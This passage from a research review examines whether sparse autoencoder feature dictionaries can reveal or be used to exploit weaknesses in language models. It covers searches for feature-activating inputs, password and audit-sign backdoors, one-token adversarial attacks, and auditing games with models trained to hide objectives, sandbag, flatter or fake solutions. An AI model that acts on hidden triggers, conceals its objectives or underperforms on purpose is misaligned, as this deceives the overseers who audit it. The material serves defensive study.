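Some results exposed poor labels. One feature was mostly active on the number "1", but its published description was misleading, so GPT-4o wrote weak examples. Judging by its known examples, another feature seemed to represent recent celebrities, but famous people from the past activated it more strongly. Someone with the model's weights can therefore use a search to check a feature's label as well as to find an input.

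*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) tested a faster-improving search on 486 features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. It produced stronger activation than three earlier methods on 70.4%, 78.6% and 84.0% of the features, respectively. Each search took about 80 seconds on one graphics processor. At that rate, one processor would take about 15 days to cover a dictionary of 16,000 features, so computing time would not stop someone with the model's weights from trying every feature in a small dictionary.

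The two studies have different but compatible results on whether to search for fluent text. When Graham and colleagues counted only fluent text, searching for fluent text beat searching without regard to fluency on 92.4% of features. When Cardoso and colleagues compared activation alone, the search without a fluency requirement produced higher activation on 63.2% of features. That search can use any string of tokens, so it has more ways to activate a feature.

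Fluency matters more for attacking a model than for understanding a feature, because a filter that looks for improbable text can catch gibberish. Cardoso and colleagues asked three people, one of them an author, to rate how clearly the texts for 60 features showed what each feature represented. Adding a fluency requirement to an older method made no significant difference to the ratings, and stronger fluency requirements reduced the features' activation.

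### Hidden triggers

High success rates on ordinary features don't show that a search can find an unknown weakness. Graham and colleagues left out features that were active on fewer than 0.001% of tokens, because their results are hard to interpret. This cutoff may exclude features for rare triggers.

They tested the search for hidden triggers more directly with models that had planted weaknesses. Some of these models answered science questions incorrectly when the prompt contained a password, and others did so when a system log contained signs that someone was auditing them. They gave the program the unwanted behavior but not the trigger, and it searched for text that made the behavior more likely. Here it targeted the model's output rather than an SAE feature.

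| Hidden trigger | Success of the better search method |
|---|---|
| One-token password | 5.1% |
| Two-token password | 0% |
| Three-token password | 0% |
| Signs of an audit | 0% |

The longer passwords are hard to find because the search changes one token at a time. If the behavior appears only when the whole password is present, finding one correct word gives no sign of progress.

These rates measure how often the search recovered the planted trigger, but an attacker could use any text that has the same effect. In models trained to drop their refusals when given a password, the search sometimes found other text that worked, and the benchmark counted these cases as failures.

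Searching for inputs worked much better with a good internal target. Graham and colleagues trained a probe to recognize the audit trigger, then searched for text that moved the activation along the probe's direction. The resulting text made the model give wrong answers in nearly 100% of cases. This is the study's best evidence that an internal direction can be used to find an input that changes an unedited model's behavior.

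But the probe needed examples of the trigger, so the researchers had to know what they were looking for. A dictionary would be more useful to someone with the model's weights if it already contained a feature for the trigger and they could recognize it. Graham and colleagues didn't test whether an SAE feature could replace the probe.

### Changing the dictionary's reading with one token

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested how easily small changes to a text could alter its SAE features. They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, with about 16,000 to 131,000 features each. The texts were harmful instructions, business news, positive reviews, and passages about art or the humanities. Each change replaced one token or added one at the end.

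In one set of tests, the researchers tried to change the whole set of active features. A single token could nearly double a text's overlap with the features of an unrelated text. When they tried only to make the features differ from the original ones, about 20% to 30% of the originals remained active.

The researchers also tried to switch individual features on or off. They succeeded with over 60% of the selected features, and with about 90% when the aim was to switch them off. In the tests aimed at matching an unrelated text, they selected features that were active on one text and inactive on the other, so they already knew that some text could activate them. The 60% therefore doesn't estimate the share of a whole dictionary's features that an attacker could control.

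The attack consistently failed to activate the features that were least active on the original text. Li and colleagues think most of these were dead features that no input can activate. But Gur-Arieh and colleagues managed to activate some features that had been listed as dead. For 1,850 such features in Gemma 2 2B, they wrote new texts based on the tokens that each feature promotes or suppresses. This activated 62% of the features from residual-stream dictionaries and 9.1% of those from MLP dictionaries. The test was lenient, since they tried many texts for each feature and only one had to activate it. Still, Li's attack may have failed partly because it was limited to one token.

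Replacing one word with a synonym also deactivated about 30% of the originally active features on average. But it never switched any of the individually selected features on or off, so targeting a specific feature seems to require a deliberate search.

### When the features change but the model's reading doesn't

Li and colleagues then checked whether their changes had altered the model's activations or mainly the SAE's description of them. For each model and type of text, they trained a linear probe on the activations to detect a broad property, such as whether an instruction was harmful. Each probe was at least 90% accurate on the original texts. They then ran each probe on 600 altered texts and measured how much more often it missed the property.

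| Property | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instruction | +2.3 points | +0.8 | 0.0 |
| Business news | +1.8 | +0.4 | 0.0 |
| Positive sentiment | +4.5 | +1.5 | +2.3 |
| Art or humanities | +1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The largest increase was 4.5 percentage points, and four of the twelve cases showed no increase. An input can therefore produce the desired feature activations in the autoencoder while the model still represents the text in much the same way. When Li and colleagues asked the models what the altered texts were about, the added tokens rarely affected the answers.

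The toy dictionary shows how this can happen. With k = 1, the activation (1, 4, 0) scores 4 for weather and 3.8 for cooking, so the encoder keeps only weather. If a small change to the text moves the activation to (1.4, 4, 0), weather still scores 4 but cooking rises to 4.04, so the encoder keeps only cooking. A probe that reads the second number would give 4 both times, even though the active feature has changed.

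The probes tested only one broad property for each type of text. A harmful instruction usually remains harmful after one token changes, so a good probe should still recognize it. The model's representation of the text could have changed in narrower ways that these probes couldn't detect. The control shows that the SAE's features can change a lot without a large change in how the model represents the text's main property, but it doesn't show that the features have no effect on behavior.

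Working jailbreaks may have a deeper effect than these one-token changes. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) found that effective jailbreaks weakened the internal representation of harmfulness in most of the models they tested.

### From input to deployed behavior

An attack that starts from a feature has to get through several steps, and researchers have measured some of them much better than others.

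| Step | Evidence so far | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Text moves the feature | Strong for many ordinary features | Rare features and large groups of features |
| The feature changes behavior | Strong for some features under steering or ablation | Whether the effect occurs at strengths that text can produce |
| Text changes behavior through the feature | Mostly correlations | Tests that separate the feature from the text's other effects |
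| The same text works on the deployed system | No direct test in these studies | The developer's instructions, filters and monitoring |

Multiplying the success rates of different steps gives the overall rate only if the steps are independent. Suppose text can change the activations of 60 out of 100 features, and steering 20 of the 100 changes a certain behavior. If the two properties were independent, about 12 features would have both, but the real number could be anywhere from 0 to 20.

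About 60% of the features that Arad and colleagues sampled had an output score below 0.01, while strong features scored around 0.8. Activating one of the low-scoring features with text would probably do little to make the model write about the same thing, although it could have other effects.

An input may also fail to activate a feature strongly enough to change the model's behavior. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the share of features that didn't respond to steering at any tested strength ranged from 2.7% in one layer of a 9-billion-parameter model to 46% in another, even after the researchers had filtered out features with very little effect on the output. If direct steering can't produce the intended response, text that moves the feature less is unlikely to do so through that feature alone. Searches can find inputs that activate a feature more strongly than known texts do, but neither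 Graham and colleagues nor Cardoso and colleagues compared those activations with the strengths needed to change behavior.

Behaviors that depend on several features are even harder to trigger. Cardoso and colleagues tried to activate pairs of features on the same token and found that some pairs were incompatible. They had more success when one feature responded to a narrow set of tokens and the other to a broad topic. Their search could also combine two broad topics. For example, it found the phrase "Stark magnet" for a feature about Marvel films and one about magnets. Removing a refusal may require changing many more features at once, including backups that become active only when others turn off.

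The evidence that text changes behavior through a particular SAE feature is mostly indirect. Persona jailbreaks strongly activate OpenAI's toxic persona feature, and some safety features become less active when jailbreaks succeed. But a jailbreak changes many things inside a model, so either pattern could be a side effect.

A better test would find an input that activates a feature and produces the behavior, then run the same input while holding the feature at its original strength. If the behavior disappeared, the feature would probably be part of the cause. If it remained, the text might be causing it in another way, or another feature might have taken over. Neither feature-activation benchmark includes such a test, because both score the activation itself. The illustration at the start of *ContextBench* shows a model complying after new text activates a feature, but it is an example of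 the idea, not a measured success rate.

Even an input that passed this test on the private copy might fail against the deployed system's instructions and filters. An exact copy should still help, because Li and colleagues found that their changes to groups of features had some effect on a different model but were notably less effective there. They couldn't test whether control of an individual feature carried over, because each model's dictionary has different features.

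## How much do dictionaries miss, and how far can their labels be trusted?

A search through a feature dictionary can miss a weakness because the dictionary has no entry for it or because the entry's label describes something else. Researchers can count the missing entries in artificial data but not in a real language model, because nobody has a complete list of the features a real model uses. In one test on artificial data, three of four SAE designs missed more than 90% of the features.

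### A test with known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space. About 20 features were active at a time. They trained four kinds of SAE on these activations: top-k, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. Each had 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active features, so it had the right size and sparsity. BatchTopK applies a limit similar to top-k's to a whole batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature. A Matryoshka SAE nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones and trains each to rebuild the activation by itself.

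In the more realistic version of the test, the most common features appeared in about 1 sample in 16 and the rarest in about 1 in 300,000. Top-k recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%. Yet all four reproduced about 71% of the variation in the original activations (their explained variance), so that score alone couldn't be used to tell which dictionary had recovered the most features.

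Even when every feature was equally common, BatchTopK closely matched only 3 of the 3,200, while top-k recovered 99.9% of them. Top-k's advantage may not carry over to language models, because its recovery can depend on how many features the SAE keeps per input, and nobody knows the right number for a real model. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another artificial test, with 128 features, in which top-k's recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when the SAE kept 50 features per input instead of 20.

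The artificial features were also independent of one another, unlike real concepts. When Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on a benchmark with related features, top-k again came closest to the true directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.64 at 20 active features. The other designs scored between 0.31 and 0.44.

### Why rare features go missing first

A missing feature adds to an SAE's training error only when it is active, so leaving out a rare one increases the error very little. With the frequencies in the *Sanity Checks* test, the most common 8% of true features account for about 55% of all feature activity and the rarest half account for about 0.7%, so an SAE could leave out that rarest half and lose less than 1% of the variance.

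Rare features also take longer to learn. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) shows that the same error in a feature's direction produces a smaller correction if the feature is rarer. If the second most common feature is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on, the slowest of 1,000 features takes at least 1,000 times as long to learn as the fastest.

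A rare feature may be unreliable even if the SAE has learned it. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) found that top-k SAEs lost reliability mainly on rare features. It linked the problem to crowding at the cutoff, where many features compete for the last few places.

This makes rare failures hard to find. Suppose a model misbehaves on a trigger that occurs once in 10 million tokens of ordinary text. A training set of 500 million tokens would contain about 50 examples of the trigger, compared with millions for common features. Even if the SAE learned a feature for the trigger, a labeling sample of 10 million tokens, the size that Paulo and colleagues used, would contain no examples of it about 37% of the time. A planted password might never occur in ordinary text, in which case training would not push the SAE to represent it. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that training on specialized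 text improves access to rare concepts, but researchers would first have to guess which specialty is relevant.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

Every practical SAE leaves part of the activation unexplained. In the toy dictionary, the cooking entry alone rebuilt (3, 4, 1) as (3, 4, 0), so the description omitted the French part of the text.

The usual score can make this missing part look much smaller than it is. In many models, a few tokens produce enormous values in a few positions of the activation, which help to direct the model's attention. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these values can place up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. An SAE rebuilds that direction almost perfectly, which hides its errors everywhere else. If w is the share of variance along the dominant direction, then approximately:

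Unexplained share of the rest = total unexplained share / (1 − w)

For example, if the dominant direction accounts for 99% of the total variance (w = 0.99) and the SAE leaves 0.3% of the total unexplained, the SAE has missed 30% of the variance outside that direction. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

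Most of the public dictionaries Delisle and Tan checked are less misleading. In Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, the error outside the dominant direction was typically within 5% of the total error, partly because some developers rescale activations before training. In Gemma Scope 2, it was about twice the total error. They also cite earlier evidence that a linear function of the activation can predict much of an SAE's error. The part of the activation that the dictionary misses therefore has structure, and a weakness that depends on it may have no entry in the dictionary.

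### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when a dictionary divides one concept among several entries. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a public dictionary for Gemma 2 2B with one feature for words beginning with a capital L and another for words beginning with a lowercase l. This split does little harm because anyone who reads the labels can recombine the two features.

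An SAE can split a concept with several dimensions into many more features than the concept has dimensions. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) studied the months of the year, which Mistral 7B represents as points on a ring. They selected 77 SAE features that responded to month names. The 12 that contributed most to the ring accounted for only 28% of the set's activity.

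Their explanation is geometric. Suppose a concept needs d dimensions, but the SAE can use only k features for it at a time, with k smaller than d. To keep the error below ε for activations of length t, the dictionary needs at least this many features, where C is a constant:

C × (t / ε)^((d − k) / k)

A ring needs two dimensions. If the SAE can use only one feature at a time to represent it, halving the permitted error doubles the minimum number of features. A harmful behavior with several dimensions could likewise be split across dozens of features, each with a narrow label and a weak effect when ablated alone.

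Absorption is harder to notice, because a feature that seems to represent a general concept stays inactive in some cases where the concept is present. Suppose one direction represents "starts with S" and a perpendicular one represents "short", both of length 1. The word "short" always starts with S, so its activation is the sum of the two. An SAE can rebuild that sum with two features at strength 1, for a total strength of 2, or with one combined feature at strength √2, about 1.41. The combined feature has the lower L1 penalty, and under a top-k rule it leaves room for another feature. Training therefore favors a "short" feature that includes the S direction, while the "starts with S" feature stays inactive on that word.

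Chanin and colleagues found this pattern in Gemma 2 2B. One feature was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short", although the model could spell the word. When they ablated a separate "short" feature, the model became much worse at naming the word's first letter. When they first removed the S direction from that feature, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and their results suggest that changing a dictionary's size or sparsity can't eliminate it.

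By the same logic, a general "fraud" feature could stay inactive on a particular kind of fraud that has its own feature. Chanin and colleagues warn that absorption is a serious problem for anyone who needs a feature to fire on every case of deceptive behavior. Absorption might also explain why deception features stayed inactive while models lied in the Secret Hitler game, although that experiment didn't test for it.

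### Dictionaries that differ between training runs

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different features if they start from different random numbers. Suppose one run learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔). Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but no direction in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other. Researchers usually require at least 0.7 to call two features the same.

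Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 top-k SAEs on GPT-2, changing only the random starting values. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in no more than 5%. These unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and their labels were much more likely to mention fragments of words. As a group, they covered nearly the same region of activation space in every run, as in the toy example. More training data reduced the unstable share, but only to about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

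Removing the unstable features barely changed GPT-2's predictions, so an ordinary user of the dictionary may not need to worry about them. Someone looking for rare weaknesses has more reason to worry, because a feature with little effect on average text could still matter on the unusual input that activates it.

The features that look most important are sometimes the least stable across training runs. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much ablating each one worsened a model's next-word predictions. In one of their tests on GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features. This happened because each run rebuilt the dominant direction from a different set of features. When they removed that direction before training, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 recurred in the affected models. An attacker or auditor who ranks features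 by ablation could therefore get a list that mostly reflects the random start of one training run.

Dictionaries also differ with the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with reference versions trained on 500 million. They paired each feature with its best counterpart in the reference dictionary, once by encoder rows and once by decoder directions. A strict match required both methods to choose the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 on each side. The table gives their results for Gemma 2 2B.

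| Training tokens | ReLU: same counterpart | ReLU: strict match | BatchTopK: same counterpart | BatchTopK: strict match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% | 83.5% | 28.9% |

By 25 to 50 million tokens, reconstruction and several other scores were often close to the reference, although most individual features still had no strict match. Looser matches can pair features that have little in common. In one example, a feature labeled for medical topics such as cancer was matched with one labeled for mathematical expressions and code.

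Even these figures may overstate how much the dictionaries overlap. In two of the three published example pairs, the matching features have the same position in both dictionaries, which suggests that the runs shared a random initialization. Runs with different initializations would probably produce fewer matches. A thief who trains a dictionary on a stolen model therefore shouldn't expect to reproduce the developer's dictionary, and either dictionary may include a weakness that the other misses.

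### How researchers score labels

In *Sanity Checks*, Korznikov and colleagues scored labels much as Paulo and colleagues did, by having a second model use each label to predict where the feature is active. The model read 100 new passages, 50 that activated the feature and 50 random ones that didn't. The score was the share it sorted correctly, so guessing would give about 0.5.

This test can easily miss absorption. The positive examples are all passages that activated the feature, so a passage that should have activated it but didn't can appear only among the 50 random ones. If the labeled concept occurs in 1 in 10,000 random passages, the chance that any of the 50 contains it is only 0.5%, so a "fraud" feature could be inactive on every passage containing disguised fraud and still get a perfect score.

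Random passages are also too easy to rule out. Almost any description that mentions fraud will correctly exclude a recipe or a football report. A stricter test would include news stories about fraud trials and honest requests for financial advice. Lamsiyah and colleagues count success on unseen positive and negative examples as moderate evidence for a label. Stronger evidence requires near misses, counterexamples and a check that the label distinguishes the feature from similar ones. Even then, an average score is weak evidence of how well a label holds for hostile text, because an attacker can search for the exceptions, and changing a single token is often enough to switch a feature off.

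Feature labels can score well even when the language model is untrained. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, and some features still got labels with high scores, although most of the features did not reappear in other runs.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that a dictionary's average label score is repeatable. Five runs on the same Gemma dictionary gave a mean of 0.839 and a standard deviation of 0.004. But Chanin couldn't check whether dictionaries that recover the true features score higher, because the artificial features in the test had no meaning for a label to describe.

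### Scores that partly random dictionaries can match

If standard scores show that an SAE has found real features, a dictionary with random parts should score much worse. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. In some dictionaries they set every feature's direction at random and kept it fixed during training. In others they did the same with the encoder, which determines what activates each feature. In a milder version, the directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

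They compared the dictionaries on label scores and on two other tests. In the probing test, a classifier had to recognize a concept such as positive sentiment from a single feature. In the editing test, changing features had to alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there. The best partly random dictionary scored 0.87 on labels, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. The results were 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing.

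No single random version did this well on everything, as the results for BatchTopK in one layer of Gemma show:

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Across all the models and layers, the fully trained dictionaries were significantly better than the partly random ones in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. The editing test may be a poor one, since every dictionary of either kind scored between 0.48 and 0.53 at the other two sites.

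The version with directions kept near random still has plenty of room to learn, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any useful direction. But when Korznikov and colleagues raised the requirement from 0.8 to 0.95, which lowers the possible similarity to a useful direction to about 0.3, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. Their conclusion that these tests can't certify a dictionary is therefore sound. They describe it as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs and "not a verdict against SAEs".

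### What agent-written labels improve

An AI agent can improve a feature's label by writing text to test it. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 propose several explanations for each feature, write sentences to test them, measure the feature's activity, and then accept, revise or reject each explanation. For comparison, GPT-5 also wrote standard labels in a single pass, in the style of Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features.

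The agent's labels were often narrower than the standard ones. One standard label described a feature in Qwen3-4B as responding to contractions with "n't". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", found no activity, and concluded that the feature responded only to "can't". It also found that a feature for locks in computer code was inactive on a sentence about locking a door. A label score based on random passages would rarely catch either error.

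Han and colleagues also asked a model to write new sentences from each label alone. A sentence counted as a success if it activated the feature at least half as strongly as the strongest known example. The success rate, averaged over the 12 combinations of model and layer, rose from 30% with standard labels to 59% with the agent's. Label-based predictions of activity on existing text improved less, from an average correlation of 0.64 to 0.71.

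These averages cover only 10 features per layer, and results varied widely. In one layer of Qwen3-4B, 23% of the sentences written from the agent's labels succeeded. The agent also starts from the ten strongest known examples, so it can easily miss a second, rarer trigger unrelated to them. It corrects labels that are too broad, but it can't add a feature the SAE never learned.

### The case for using SAEs anyway

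Defenders of SAEs can reply that these are faults of particular designs. Matryoshka training is meant to reduce absorption by making the smallest nested dictionary reconstruct activations without the specialized features outside it. Dalili and Mahdavi give each concept a group of directions instead of one, which reduced absorption in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B but worsened reconstruction in GPT-2. *C²R* (2026) adds a training penalty to reduce splitting and absorption. In a check on 26 features for initial letters, absorption was no worse for uncommon letters such as Q and J, but even those letters are far more common than the trigger of a rare failure.

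The method in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* compensates for a feature's rarity by dividing the correction it receives by its frequency. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs and built a new dictionary from those that recurred most often, with almost no loss of explained variance. This makes the dictionary more dependable but may discard rare features, which tend to be unstable.

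It is hard to tell how much these designs help. In the *Sanity Checks* test, the Matryoshka SAE recovered somewhat more medium-frequency features but fewer of the most common ones, and it still found less than a tenth of the features overall. Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka variants on Gemma 2 2B, three times each, and only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished them. On several popular measures, a different variant scored best in each repetition. Larger differences between designs were easier to detect.

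A dictionary doesn't have to be complete to be useful. OpenAI's toxic persona feature changed GPT-4o's behavior regardless of what its dictionary lacked. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a feature can be useful for controlling a model even if the explanation of how it works is wrong. An incomplete dictionary can still suggest weaknesses that nobody had thought to test for.

### Finding one weakness and finding all of them

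An attacker needs to find only one real weakness, but a defender must find all of them to guarantee safety. Suppose a model has 20 weaknesses and a dictionary reveals each one independently with the same probability. The table shows what this would mean for each side. Its first two rows use the recovery rates from the artificial test.

| Chance of revealing each weakness | Chance of revealing at least one | Chance of revealing all 20 |
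|---|---|---|
| 8% | 81% | Practically zero |
| 43% | Over 99.9% | About 1 in 21 million |
| 95% | Over 99.9% | 36% |
| 99% | Over 99.9% | 82% |

A dictionary that misses 92% of a model's weaknesses would still probably reveal at least one to an attacker (an 81% chance). The chance of a successful attack is lower, because the attacker still has to recognize the weakness among many false leads and find an input that triggers it. Even a dictionary that misses only 5% would usually leave the developer with at least one undiscovered weakness.

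Real weaknesses are also unlikely to be independent. Rare features tend to go missing together, so a second dictionary of the same design may reveal few of the weaknesses that the first one missed. The weaknesses that a dictionary does reveal will mostly involve common features, and a developer's ordinary tests are more likely to have found those weaknesses already.

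## Have auditors with dictionaries found hidden behaviors?

Auditors with feature dictionaries have sometimes found a behavior that other researchers had planted in a model, but methods that use only the model's text have usually done as well or better. The evidence comes from auditing games, the closest available test of whether a dictionary can reveal an unknown weakness. One team trains a model to misbehave in a particular way. A second team tries to find out what the first team did, with extensive access to the model. The first team can score the attempt because it knows the answer, which is impossible with a natural weakness that nobody has found yet.

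The games also help separate discovery from confirmation. A dictionary leads to a discovery if its features give the auditor an idea that turns out to be right. Confirming an existing suspicion is much easier, because some label in a dictionary of tens of thousands of features will probably fit almost any one.

### A model with a hidden objective

The best-known auditing game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 Anthropic study. The target is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that does whatever it predicts a reward model would score highly. A reward model is a second model that stands in for human raters during training.

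*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic planted this objective. Anthropic first trained the model on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences while concealing that it was doing so. To win, an auditor has to find the motive behind the behavior, not just notice a symptom such as chocolate in a recipe.

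*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) notes that three of four human teams found the hidden behavior. Their success can't be credited to the dictionary alone. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, earlier successes in this auditing game relied crucially on access to the training data, where an auditor could find the documents about the fictional study.

AI agents can play the same game many times, because each run starts with no memory of the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an agent that could chat with the model, use interpretability tools and search the training data won 13% of the time. When the researchers pooled the findings of many agents, the rate rose to 42%. They described the interpretability tools and the data search as key to winning. They had used this game to develop the agents, so the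 agents may win less often on an unfamiliar model.

Agents could win with an SAE whose training text included the invented documents, but they failed with one whose text left them out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worry that an SAE may work as a complicated search tool for incriminating training data. This is plausible because an SAE trained on the documents can learn a feature for reward-model bias, and the labeling model, given those same documents, will more or less describe the planted objective. Someone who had stolen only the model's weights wouldn't have the documents.

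The same team repeated the game with an SAE trained only on general text. The auditor was a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent, and the team varied its tools and data. The SAE did not reliably raise the auditor's success rate in any configuration. It revealed features for individual quirks, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea of reward-model bias that connected them. Knowing the quirks might be enough for an attacker, but a developer who fixed them one at a time would leave their common cause in place.

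Agents did better with a different tool, a natural language autoencoder (NLA). An NLA consists of one model that describes an activation in words and another that rebuilds the activation from the description. With it, agents could find the objective without any access to the training data. The NLA had an advantage because it started as a copy of the target model, so it contained some information from the invented documents. The team also used earlier research on the same model to choose which layer to inspect. At a later layer, the NLA's descriptions no longer mentioned reward models, though they did mention specific quirks.

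Features are more informative when the hidden behavior is already known. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, a small follow-up on a public model that Anthropic had trained to be deceptive, found 43 features whose activity differed reliably between replies that concealed and replies that confessed. The difference disappeared when the analysis covered whole conversations instead of only the assistant's replies. Finding the features also required replies already sorted into those two groups.

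### AuditBench

A single planted objective is a narrow test, so Sheshadri and colleagues built a benchmark of 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or passing off fake solutions to impossible coding problems. The team planted each behavior in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing the behavior, and then used two methods to train the models not to disclose it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the behavior.

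The agent won 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% with the best additional tool. That tool used another model to write many varied passages for the target to continue outside the usual chat format, and it needed no access to activations. SAEs gave little benefit for any type of model.

The clearest success for SAEs involved a model that was skeptical of AI regulation when discussing specific legislation. The table shows how many of the agent's 16 runs found this behavior in one version of the model.

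| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Successful runs out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| SAE features | 8 |
| Activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations | 14 |
| Many generated questions, with the start of each answer supplied | 15 |
| Many generated passages to continue | 15 |

The SAE showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias appeared. This was a real discovery, since nobody had told the agent where to look. By Fisher's exact test, chance alone would give the SAE a lead this large only about 0.8% of the time. But the researchers picked this example from 56 models, so one such gap wouldn't be very surprising by chance. They had also used this model, among others, to tune the tools, including the rule for choosing which features to show the agent, so the result may not carry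 over to new models.

In another case, the SAE produced a useful clue but the agents didn't understand it. One feature from the model that faked coding solutions concerned input and output formats in programming contests. The agents responded with generic questions about puzzles and code and didn't discover the faking. A good hypothesis is fairly easy to check, but the agents didn't think of one.

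The SAE tool may also have done poorly because its features came from 50 fixed, general questions, and a behavior that arises only in a particular context might not show up in those features. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the tools that read or edit activations helped expose this. When the agent had the model write the user's side of many conversations, the model produced users from Anthropic, and the agent found the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. An SAE tool that let the agent choose its own text might do better.

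Stronger concealment also made tools that read or edit activations less useful. On models that had received the more effective training against confessing, these tools lowered the success rate by an average of 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. They can produce false leads that waste an agent's time. Steering toward honesty was the clearest example, because it often made models admit to faults they didn't have.

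### Searching for hidden ability

Sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, is harder to detect than most planted behaviors. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had a red team prepare five models for a blue team to classify. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, were sandbaggers made from Llama 3.3 70B. Cedar imitated a much weaker model on many tasks, while Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges. Both did better when the input contained a secret signal. The other three were benign, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the blue team.

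In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to question the models, read their test transcripts and apply probes for deception. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It judged each benign model more than 90% likely to be sandbagging and concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy. One of the benign models was a small, trusted model with extra layers that only made it look larger. The team expected more from a model of that apparent size, so its ordinary mistakes seemed suspicious.

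The probes correctly pointed to Cedar, but the blue team didn't trust them. The double negatives had also triggered the probes on a benign model, and the team had no clean way to correct for this.

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer to a test question greatly improved its scores, which exposed it as a sandbagger. The team still classified only two models correctly, because it ran out of time to try the same training on Oak's hacking challenges and became less suspicious of Oak. Later analysis showed that this training would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points.

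Nobody used an SAE during the game, because training one for each model would have taken too much time and effort. Taylor and colleagues tried SAEs afterwards, using a public Goodfire dictionary for the original Llama. They looked only at Cedar and Oak, which they already knew were sandbaggers. The follow-up was therefore not blind and can't show that a dictionary would have changed the outcome.

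Some features did look suspicious. Features for programming errors, hedging and refusal tended to be among the most active features more often in Cedar and Oak than in the original Llama. In Cedar, a feature labeled as the assistant admitting it might be wrong was more active on the tests than in ordinary chat. But it was not among the most active features, so an auditor reading down the list would probably have missed it. It was also unusually weak in Cedar's ordinary chats, which makes the contrast look larger, and its strength was only weakly related to the amount of sandbagging.

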